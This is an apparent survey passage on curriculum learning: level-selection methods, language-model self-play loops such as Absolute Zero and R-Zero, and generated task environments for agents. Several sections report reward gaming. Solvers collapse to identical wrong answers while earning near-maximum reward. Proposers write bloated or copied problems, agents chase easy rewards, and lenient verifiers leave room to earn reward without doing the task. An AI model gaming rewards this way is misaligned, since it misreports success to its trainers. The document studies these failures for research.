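*No Regrets* shows that two estimates of regret are poor, but this leaves open whether regret itself is a good basis for choosing levels. Rutherford and colleagues tested this in single-robot JaxNav by scoring each level by 1−p, which is nearly equal to true regret when the level is solvable. When they drew only solvable levels, this method matched SFL. When they also included unsolvable levels, it did badly because every unsolvable level received the top score.

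Monette and colleagues found stronger evidence for regret in Minigrid, where a program can calculate the best possible return. Their method, NCC, learns a probability for each level in a stored set. Levels with high scores become more likely, and a bonus for variety keeps the probability from concentrating on one level. They proved that this training finds a policy that small adjustments can no longer improve, even against the worst mix of levels. The proof requires a fixed set of levels and other restrictions, but the researchers dropped some of these requirements in their experiments because they hurt performance.

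Over ten seeds on Minigrid, NCC with true regret did much better on the worst-case test than any other method, including SFL. In XLand-Minigrid, where nobody can compute regret, NCC beat earlier methods only when it used learnability as its score. The choice of score therefore depends on whether the designer can compute the best possible return, which for most tasks would require solving them first.

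Monette and colleagues also extended learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. Their score multiplies the spread of an agent's returns on a level by a bell curve centred on the agent's average return across levels. They added the bell curve because, in several environments, the spread was high on levels where the agent did very poorly. With this score, both SFL and NCC beat PLR on Craftax, a survival game with many skills to learn.

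### Levels that random sampling rarely finds

Selecting from random levels works only if some of them are useful. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) adds a key and a locked door to Minigrid. In most random mazes, the agent can reach the goal without using either. The agent learns to fetch the key from the small share of mazes where the door blocks the only route, and random sampling produces these even less often when the mazes are larger.

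DEGen therefore uses a learned designer again, with two changes. It builds only the part of the maze that the agent can see and adds more as the agent explores. The designer network then receives rewards throughout the episode and makes no decisions about parts of the maze that the agent never sees.

The second change is a new estimate of regret called maximised negative advantage. It gives a level a high score when the agent's predicted return is high and then falls. Suppose the value network predicts a return of 0.9 when the agent is near the key, but only 0.2 after the agent walks past it. The gap of 0.7 suggests that a better policy could have gained more. A value network that overestimates returns could also give impossible levels a high score, so the program sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

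Mead and colleagues compared the methods on hand-drawn mazes that required the key, with eight runs each. When agents trained on 13 by 13 mazes, DEGen did best and PLR with the new estimate came second. SFL did poorly, and PLR with either old estimate did extremely poorly. Every method did worse when trained on 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 mazes, but DEGen's lead over PLR and ACCEL grew, even though both used the new estimate. An ordinary learned designer that built the whole maze in advance had already done much worse than every other method in Minigrid without keys.

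DEGen took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, and Mead and colleagues gave each method the same number of agent updates rather than the same computing time. They did not test whether replay would catch up if given four times as long to search. DEGen also requires knowing which settings affect what the agent can see at each moment, which is easy in a grid but hard in a three-dimensional game or robot simulator.

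A language model can also use its knowledge of the task to find rare levels. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, write levels for Craftax as Python programs. Each program can change the terrain, the agent's starting equipment and even the rules of combat. Their system, DiCode, picks an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time, favouring levels with high learnability. The language model receives a description of that level and the agent's success rates on various skills, then describes a new level in words and writes its code. In one case, the agent could make iron armour with the materials and workstations nearby, so the model wrote a version of the level without them.

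All methods trained for two billion steps, and DiCode's count included its steps in generated levels.

| Training method | Average return in Craftax |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.6 |
| DiCode with randomly chosen parent levels | 46.4 |
| DiCode with a 30-billion-parameter model | 44.4 |
| DiCode, choosing only the goal of each level | 42.8 |
| Ordinary training on new random worlds | 41.6 |
| DiCode without information on the agent or earlier levels | 41.1 |

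These results are averages over eight seeds for DiCode and ordinary training, and over five for the other versions. DiCode's agents defeated a gnome warrior, a late-game opponent, in 15% of episodes, while agents trained with earlier methods never did. The version without feedback did no better than ordinary training, so the language model's knowledge of the game was not enough by itself.

Ordinary training was also the strongest baseline, and neither PLR nor SFL beat it. In this comparison, both methods could choose only among random terrains. Every terrain requires the same long sequence of skills, so selecting some over others brings little benefit.

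Generating levels also created a reward problem, because Craftax rewards easy things such as eating, and agents collected these rewards instead of pursuing a generated level's goal. As a result, the language model received low success rates for levels that were not too hard. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by manually adding a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's recent return in the ordinary game.

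### Larger training runs

Studies with billions of training steps have found mixed benefits from curricula. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) used Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. Agents trained with PLR got higher returns than those trained on random levels, but on the most complex puzzles PLR kept replaying levels with high estimated regret that the agent rarely solved. Part of the problem was that the agent's network weights grew and its value predictions got worse during training. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the network learned values improved PLR, SFL and ACCEL without any change to how they chose levels.

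*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) calls SFL the best method on Kinetix and found that an agent trained with it kept improving for much longer when it trained in more copies of the environment at once. A team whose agent has stopped improving may therefore gain more from adjusting the learning algorithm than from a new way to choose levels.

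Replay clearly saved time in a driving simulator. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo instead of random levels. With 1,000 scenes and three runs per method, PLR reached 99% success on new scenes a billion steps earlier than uniform random sampling and cut training time by 77%. Updating the curriculum took only about 1% of the time. With 80,000 scenes, PLR with learnability as its score and a hand-written rule that favoured scenes with many vehicles both needed 72% fewer steps than random sampling. The rule had given no such advantage with fewer scenes, so a designer could not have counted on it.

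Choosing levels by regret made training faster, but random sampling eventually reached the same success rate. Policies trained with random sampling also scored higher on some measures of similarity to human driving. Choosing different scenes could not correct this, because the reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

DeepMind has used automatic task selection in some of the largest projects of this kind. In 2021 it trained agents in XLand, a space of simulated three-dimensional worlds with about 10¹⁶ possible landscapes and 10¹⁸ possible games. A game might reward a player for holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow cube. The software drew a random task, and the agent and a control policy that acted randomly or did nothing each attempted it ten times. The software discarded the task if the agent almost always did well, if the control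 policy did too well, or if the agent did not beat the control policy by a set margin. Otherwise, the task was used for training.

The thresholds for these three tests also changed during training, because DeepMind trained many agents at once and regularly replaced weaker ones with copies of stronger ones, whose thresholds were copied with slight changes. Learning was much slower without the task selection. The finished agents could play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had not seen in training. DeepMind achieved this by filtering random tasks, without using a designer network or estimating regret. Koprulu and colleagues cite a later DeepMind project, from 2023, as evidence that PLR also works at large scale. Both projects were research in simulated worlds.

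## Language models that set problems for themselves

Level generators rearrange parts of an existing environment, such as walls, keys or roads. A language model can write a problem from scratch, in words or code, and the same model or a copy of it can try to solve the problem. In this form of self-play, the *proposer* writes problems and the *solver* answers them. The roles resemble Alice and Bob in asymmetric self-play, but Alice had to carry out each task before setting it. A proposer can write a problem that has no answer, or one that is hard in a way that doesn't help the solver learn.

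### The loop in Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles, using problems about short Python programs. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds up the squares of some numbers, the input is 1, 2 and 3, and the output is 14. The model may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives 14, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. For the first two types, each round works like this:

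1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a program and an input that should differ from them.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. If it runs without errors, its output becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and the interpreter checks each answer.
4. The proposer earns 1 − p, where p is the share of correct attempts, but earns nothing if p is 0 or 1. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one.
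5. Both sets of rewards update the model's weights.

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer earns 0.875 for a problem the solver gets right once and 0.5 for one it gets right four times. The proposer therefore does best by writing the hardest problems the solver can still occasionally solve.

Huang and colleagues introduced R-Zero later in 2025. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. Two copies of one model take turns to train: the proposer writes mathematics problems in ordinary language, and the solver answers them. R-Zero has no interpreter and counts the solver's most common answer as correct. In their experiments, the solver answers each problem ten times. If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns the smaller of a and 1 − a when a is between 0.3 and 0.7,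 so the reward peaks when half the answers agree. R-Zero also penalises problems worded much like others in the same batch.

A majority vote can be wrong. If five of ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are something else, the proposer earns the highest possible reward and the solver trains towards 12, even if the correct answer is 15. A question that makes no sense could produce the same split.

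### The group-relative update

R-Zero trains both models with *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, the common procedure that compares several answers to one prompt. The model writes G answers, which earn rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. It also limits how far one update can change the probabilities and penalises divergence from a reference model. The group's average replaces the value network that many other algorithms train to predict returns.

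If 4 of 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success strongly. But if all 16 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the pull towards the reference model remains. This is why both systems withhold reward from a proposer whose problems are too easy or too hard.

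The same arithmetic applies when a solver earns reward for agreeing with itself. If all the answers in a group agree, the group produces no update, whether the answers are right or wrong.

### The first gains, and later tests

Absolute Zero used no human-written problems after pretraining. Its best model with 7 billion parameters nevertheless scored 1.8 points higher, averaged over coding and mathematics, than earlier models trained on human-written problems, some on tens of thousands. Larger models gained more. Among models specialised in code, those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Practice on code also helped with mathematics. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved their mathematics averages by 10.9 and 15.2 points, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning on expert-written coding problems gained 0.65 points on average. Zhao and colleagues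 noticed that a Llama model occasionally wrote worrying chains of reasoning during self-play, and they called for work on safer training.

Dineen and colleagues later trained the Qwen3 base models with these methods, as did Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*.

| Average mathematics score | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, before training | 42.6 | 49.3 |
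| Absolute Zero | 46.5 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | 48.9 | 54.7 |
| Dineen and colleagues, before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |

R-Zero raised the larger model's score by 5.4 points in one study and 0.5 in the other. The studies used different sets of tests, and Dineen and colleagues reported results from the last of five rounds, even if an earlier round was better. They also graded the solver against the proposer's answer rather than the majority answer. So R-Zero can help, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the details of training.

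It is also unclear how much new ability the gains represent. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared models before and after training with Absolute Zero. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the original models solved slightly more when given many, although that second difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more likely to produce answers they could already reach.

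### Removing the filter

Absolute Zero uses its interpreter as a *gate* to select which problems enter training, and also to decide which answers earn reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two uses. Its gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, every response in a readable format entered the training pool.

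They also varied the rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with the other answers in a group of 16 that it gave to the same problem. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, as judged against either the interpreter's output or the proposer's own claimed answer.

Pu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in seven configurations on each of two tasks. The main task was to predict the output of a Python program. The second used a small invented language with 15 operators, which the model could not have learned in pretraining. Every accepted expression in this language has exactly one whole number as its value.

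| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Interpreter | Correct answers | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Correct answers | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Correct answers | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
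| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreement reached 0.67, almost as high as one rewarded for correct answers. With the gate off, every configuration fell to nearly zero.

The runs failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, they earned almost the maximum reward while getting almost everything wrong, and the reward could not correct them because identical answers produce no update. Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on how Python displays decimals, so matching the recorded output was partly luck.

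In the small language, which cannot produce ambiguous programs, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed close to their starting level without a gate. An environment that only allows well-defined problems therefore serves the same purpose as the gate. The gate's benefit was also less certain on this task. Accuracy was 0.60 to 0.63 with the gate, compared with 0.50 and 0.58 for the solvers that had correct answers but no gate. With 150 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04.

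Surprisingly, among the ungated Python runs that rewarded the solver for agreement, the run whose proposer was judged by the interpreter collapsed faster than the run whose proposer was judged by its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that the informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer, right or wrong. In the small language, however, the run with the informed proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18, so the evidence for this effect comes mainly from the Python task.

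### How leaky a gate can be

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates that admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. They used the configuration in which neither model's reward depended on the interpreter. Python accuracy was 0.674 when the gate admitted no failing programs, 0.668 when it admitted 5% of them, and 0.651 at 20%, but it fell to 0.004 at 40%.

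Measurements from training showed the problem earlier. With a leak of only 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, which test accuracy alone would not have shown. A broad average of several tests did not show even the collapse at 40%, where the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 when the gate stayed strict throughout. Yet a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Chance differences between runs may explain part of this discrepancy, so the safe leak rate is uncertain even for this one model and task.

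Errors appear to do more harm in self-play than in training on a fixed set of problems. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a verifier with up to 15% wrong labels still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one. In self-play, a bad problem that enters the pool can also influence what the proposer writes next.

With a strict gate, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from replayed problems, and stopped improving after about 440. By the end of the strictest leak-rate run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool.

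### Needlessly complex problems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues at Stanford found a different fault in longer runs (*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, 2026). They trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They then measured how many of a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems the solver had proved at least once.

In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer sees a target theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts each theorem eight times. The proposer's reward is the product of two scores:

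reward = difficulty score × guide score

The difficulty score is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. A third copy of the model, the *guide*, takes both theorems as input and produces the guide score, which rates whether the new theorem is relevant and clearly stated. All three copies started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in Lean.

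Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long theorems that joined many statements with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its conclusions grew to almost ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of these theorems, so they earned reward and supplied plenty of training data, but they were less useful for proving the targets. With the guide, the proposer's theorems stayed close to the targets in length and form.

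After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version proved with four attempts at each. But the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successful proofs, and its total counted every theorem it had proved in any round. The result shows that a small model with enough computation can work through a particular set of hard problems. It doesn't show that the model had become better than the larger one at proving theorems in general.

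Ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets is a fairer comparison. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the number of theorems proved over time and estimated that self-play would level off 7% higher than ordinary training. Self-play solved almost a tenth of 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved, although it ran for about twice as many attempts.

The guide accounts for only part of this lead. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and these estimates varied by about 1.1% when the curve was refitted to random halves of the data. Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more. A version with neither the guide nor the targets did no better than ordinary training, even though its proposer wrote many suitably difficult theorems. Freezing the proposer also gave worse results than training it without a guide, because the solver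 soon mastered everything the frozen proposer tended to write.

The solver can also make self-play fail. With CISPO, a group-based update similar to GRPO, the solver's answers quickly became almost identical, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer then earned no reward and stopped learning, and self-play did no better than ordinary training. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved at most half the time.

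### Lost variety

Goal generators tend to keep choosing goals in one corner of a room, and proposers that write text tend to lose variety in a similar way. When Dineen and colleagues ran R-Zero, the proposer's problems lost most of their variety between the first and second rounds. R-Zero's penalty for repetition did not prevent this, because it compares wording, and a proposer can write the same kind of problem in different words.

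Their remedy, *vocabulary dropout*, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments in the proposer's vocabulary. The selection changes with every batch, so the proposer cannot rely on one successful template. Symbols needed for formatting are always available.

| Average mathematics score after five rounds | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
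| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| R-Zero, 15% of vocabulary blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| R-Zero, 25% of vocabulary blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary improved the larger model by 4.4 points but made the smaller model worse, apparently because the smaller model could not find good alternatives for the blocked words. Someone using the method with a new model would have to experiment to find how much of the vocabulary to block.

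To test whether the problems themselves were better, Dineen and colleagues took the final sets written by the larger models and kept only problems whose answers GPT-5 mini confirmed. A fresh 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 after training on the set written with dropout and 38.2 after training on the ordinary set. Wrong answers therefore cannot explain the advantage, but quantity might explain some of it. By another model's count, the run with dropout produced 325 correct problems in the useful range of difficulty, compared with 163 without dropout.

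Dropout did not keep the problems accurate. In every run, the share with correct answers fell over the five rounds, from 56–81% to 32–39%. A solver may give different answers to the same problem because it is hard or because it is badly written, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, pays the proposer for variety instead. The method, Prism, first sorts about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups with similar meaning. It assigns each new problem to the nearest group and multiplies its difficulty reward by

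1 + 5 × exp(−n/n̄)

where n is a running count of recent problems in that group and n̄ is the average count over all groups. The multiplier is 6 for a group that the proposer has never visited and about 2.8 for one with an average count. Since it multiplies the difficulty reward, an unsolvable problem earns nothing, however unusual it is. Prism had the best score on six of seven mathematics tests and beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on one set of competition problems. But it also changed the preferred success rate from 50% to 75% and restarted the proposer from the latest solver in every round, so the bonus for variety may not deserve all the credit.

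*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, a method that gives the proposer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty problems from both people and the proposer. Mishra objects that such examples bias the proposer towards the topics people happened to choose.

### Running out of things to learn

Several researchers attribute the trouble to the loop as a whole. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a loop stalls when its problems no longer contain structure the model can learn. Trivial problems contain little structure, while problems far beyond the model may contain plenty that it can't distinguish from noise.

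To estimate learnable information, they train a model on the generated data and record how well it predicts each piece of text when it first sees it and again when training has finished. The total improvement measures how much the model learned:

learnable information ≈ Σ (loss at first sight − loss after training)

Random characters have a high loss at both times, so they contribute little. In small experiments with Absolute Zero's problem types, this quantity fluctuated widely over the rounds instead of growing. Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, growing the model, and having the system seek outside information. They present the experiments as diagnostic and concede that learnable structure need not be useful for the task, so the measure cannot replace accuracy.

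Wang and colleagues' measure, published in September 2026, is cheaper and gives a rule for stopping. After each round, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's problems and answers. They then compare how badly it predicts the next round's text:

gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

If the small model predicts both equally well, the new round resembles the old one. In a 15-round run of R-Zero with a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4.

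| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

By round 15, the model was solving fewer problems, and in fewer ways. The stopping rule, which needs no test problems with known answers, ends training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. In six runs with various methods, it raised average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the average for each run's best checkpoint. The full method also gives more weight to unfamiliar samples. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 53.6 on mathematics, compared with 52.5 for the stopping rule alone and 50.2 for the loop with neither.

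This measure detects novelty, not learnable information in Liu and colleagues' sense. The small model would predict random characters poorly, so a round full of them would score very highly. The rule can therefore detect when a loop repeats itself but not when it drifts into nonsense. Stopping can also only prevent a decline, not extend learning. Dineen and colleagues note that R-Zero's original procedure ended after three rounds, which in this run would have been one round before the peak.

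### Rewarding problems that move the solver the right way

Problems of equal difficulty can differ in value, as the long theorems with many "or"s showed. The most direct way to find a problem's value is to train a copy of the solver on it and see whether the copy improves. A method called SOAR does this for groups of problems but requires many extra training runs.

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses gradients to estimate the improvement. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a new problem with a verified solution, and let h be the gradient of its loss on some reference problems. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the reference loss by about η(g · h). The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so practising the new problem should then help with the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between g and h, which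 lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on their lengths. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer can earn this reward only for problems that the solver solves in some attempts but not others.

In the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 human-written mathematics problems, which were never given to the proposer. All the runs used Absolute Zero's loop and the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Proposer's reward | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | GPU-hours |
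|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 46.6% | 40.5% | |
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

The last two rows average three runs, while the row without a proposer reward comes from a single run. Part of alignment's lead over the difficulty reward came from extra computation. At 69 GPU-hours, the lead was 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. Mathematics scores varied by almost 3 points between runs, so the evidence for an advantage there is weak.

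A second experiment used Bailey and colleagues' theorems in Lean. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference was that theorem's proof. By iteration 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies of the ones it received, often with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed reduced copying to below 0.5%. This version took 40% fewer GPU-hours than the difficulty reward to prove the same number of theorems. After 150 iterations, however, the totals were 2,031 and 2,010, with one run per method.

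### The cost of measuring difficulty

Almost all these rewards depend on the solver's success rate, which is measured by having the solver attempt every proposed problem several times. In *CompassPlay*'s coding runs with the difficulty reward, these attempts took 72 of the 163 seconds in each training step, or 44%, while updating the model's weights took 8%. The gradient calculation lengthened the step from 163 to 222 seconds.

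The estimates are still rough. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. If the true rate is 5%, all eight attempts fail about two-thirds of the time, and the proposer then gets no reward for a problem that might have been valuable. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts.

A network that predicted difficulty, like the judge that Racanière and colleagues trained for goals, could avoid many of these attempts. But a proposer that writes text could exploit the predictor, earning reward for problems that only look moderately difficult.

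Measuring improvement directly takes far more compute than gradient alignment. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation of SOAR, each step needed 16 short training runs. Twenty steps used 109 GPU-hours, which was more than gradient alignment used for 200 steps, and gave lower accuracy.

### What limits self-play

Pu and colleagues regard the gate as the binding constraint, and their experiments make a strong case that a bad gate can ruin a run. But a gate can check that a problem has a definite answer without showing that it is worth solving. Lean's proof checker is about as strict as a verifier can be, yet Bailey and colleagues' proposer still drifted towards uselessly complex problems. Wang and colleagues likewise saw accuracy rise, level off and fall in every method they followed for 15 rounds, including Absolute Zero with its interpreter.

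*CompassPlay* puts more weight on the proposer's reward, as do Bailey and colleagues. Evidence that the exact formula matters is mixed. When Chae and colleagues changed Absolute Zero's reward to peak at a 50% success rate, as R-Zero's does, accuracy fell by 2%. In the *CompassPlay* experiments, coding scores were about 2 points higher when the proposer was rewarded for difficulty than when it was not rewarded at all, but mathematics scores were no higher. Rewards that depend on a problem's purpose have done somewhat better, but they need target theorems or reference problems from outside the loop.

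That dependence supports the view that information is the real limit. Prism and R-Few also draw on human-written problems, and Wang and colleagues gained another 2.1 points by adding outside data after their loop had stalled. Vocabulary dropout is harder to reconcile with this view, because it raised the larger model's score by 4.4 points without any outside information. At least some loops therefore stall before the model has learned all it could from itself.

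These explanations may apply at different stages, with a bad gate causing early collapse and a lack of useful new problems causing the later plateau. Nobody has yet varied all three factors in one experiment. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, while Bailey and colleagues' main run generated more than 6 billion tokens and revealed a fault that might not have appeared in shorter runs. Most of the tests used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a much larger proposer would make the same mistakes.

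## Generated environments for language-model agents and the market for hand-built ones

A proposer in self-play only has to write a problem that a program can check. Language models also work as agents that edit files, run commands and click through websites, and a task for such an agent needs an environment, which is working software with its files and data. Engineers build many environments by hand and sell them to AI developers, but language models now write them too.

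### How a language model builds a task

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, generate tasks for agents that type commands into a Linux terminal. Starting from a rough idea, a language model creates five parts in order:

1. The instruction states the task exactly, including the name and format of every file the agent must read or write.
2. The environment consists of the input files and a script that installs the necessary software in a *container*, an isolated system that a program can quickly recreate.
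3. The reference solution is a program that completes the task.
4. The verifier is a set of tests that inspect the agent's results and give a reward of 1 or 0.
5. The configuration sets limits on time and memory.

At each step the model can read everything it wrote earlier, which helps prevent mistakes such as a test for a file that does not exist.

A simple check is to run the reference solution and see whether it passes the tests. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to four ways of prompting a model to rewrite existing tasks. Each method had to build about 200 tasks to get 100 acceptable ones. Training on the accepted tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on one set of terminal tasks from 40.0% to between 43.2% and 49.2%, depending on the method. The best method first measured how often the model solved each original task, then asked for a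 harder, easier or different version. It beat the best fixed prompt by 2.4 points, so the choice of version accounted for about a quarter of its gain.

If the reference solution passes the tests, the task is possible. But this check does not detect tests that accept any solution or tests that accept only the reference solution.

### Tests that reject correct work

Suppose an agent has to list every customer who spent more than $100. The reference solution sorts the names alphabetically, and the tests compare the agent's file with the reference file line by line. An agent that lists the same customers by amount spent gets no reward, although the instruction did not specify an order. Training then makes this correct approach less likely. Peng and colleagues warn that a model can easily write such tests when it has just seen the solution.

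They therefore tell the model to look for flaws in each test before finalising it. The model imagines a lazy student who hands in an empty file or made-up data, and tightens the test if this would pass. It then imagines an expert who solved the task another way, and loosens the test if the expert would fail. The method is limited by how well the model can foresee other solutions.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) starts from the solution instead of the question. In its worked example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark" this quarter. Before any data exists, a language model writes a *blueprint* that specifies which deliveries count, where the agent can find the required standard and what it must conclude. The model then creates two tables and adds traps, such as a threshold of 85% that applies to a different measure. Software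 runs the blueprint's calculation on the finished tables and finds that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, below the required 90%.

The verifier accepts any rate within one percentage point of that figure, but it also checks parts of the agent's method. One check requires the agent to apply three filters at the same time, so an agent that applied them one after another might fail even if its answer was correct.

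Faulty tasks can also look like hard ones. In another experiment by Noronha and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.3 on 57% of 350 newly generated office tasks. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, and the model scored below 0.3 on 39% of them. The number of apparently hard tasks had fallen from about 200 to 109, so faults probably explained almost half of the original low scores. A filter based only on success rates could have let some of these faulty tasks into training. Generating a task cost only $2 to $4 in a separate run, but people inspected every task that remained in this experiment.

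### From generated tasks to a trained agent

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, carried the process through to a trained agent. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Z.AI, wanted an agent that could operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and using a virtual mouse and keyboard. Their pipeline works like this:

1. A language model reads documentation about an application and writes a task with a verifier in Python.
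2. A second model reviews the text, checking that the instruction is clear and the verifier's logic is sound.
3. A third model tries the task on a running desktop, checking that the goal is reachable and that the verifier scores the outcome correctly.
4. If either review finds a fault, the task may go back for another round.
5. The agent attempts each finished task several times, and the software drops tasks that it almost always or almost never completes.

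In one generated task, the agent has to change the style of all the text in a presentation. After the software saves the finished file, the verifier reads the relevant property of every piece of text and gives a reward of 1 only if every value matches the requested one.

After initial training, the pipeline also makes new tasks from the agent's own attempts. It splits a failed task into smaller ones, starting from the point where the agent went wrong, and joins several solved tasks into a harder one. In all, it produced more than 24,000 tasks, and nearly 3,000 of them passed every filter. During training, the software favours tasks that the agent completes about half the time, much like the learnability rule for levels.

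Lv and colleagues train only the agent and prompt other models to write and check the tasks. Most pipelines of this kind prompt a generator and filter its output, whereas self-play often uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes tasks.

The main test was OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks on which people score 72.4%. An agent based on a 9-billion-parameter model reached 68.7%, up from 43.9% before training. It reached 64.6% when trained without the tasks made from its own attempts, and 63.7% when the software did not select tasks by difficulty. Almost none of the training tasks closely resembled a test task, but they covered the same applications as the benchmark, so the result does not show how well the agent would handle unfamiliar software.

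Experts also reviewed 160 attempts and agreed with the verifiers 82.5% of the time. The verifiers had rejected 17 of the 117 attempts that the experts judged successful (15%) and rewarded 11 of the 43 failures (26%). On tasks involving the operating system itself, all ten attempts had succeeded, but the verifiers rejected four. The agent still improved a great deal, so a verifier does not have to be very reliable to be useful. But rewarding a quarter of failures gives an agent plenty of opportunity to learn to earn reward without completing the task.

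Each accepted task cost about $1 to generate. Even if the $1 applies to each of the 24,000 tasks, the cost is only about $8 for each of the 3,000 that remained.

### Websites with impossible tasks

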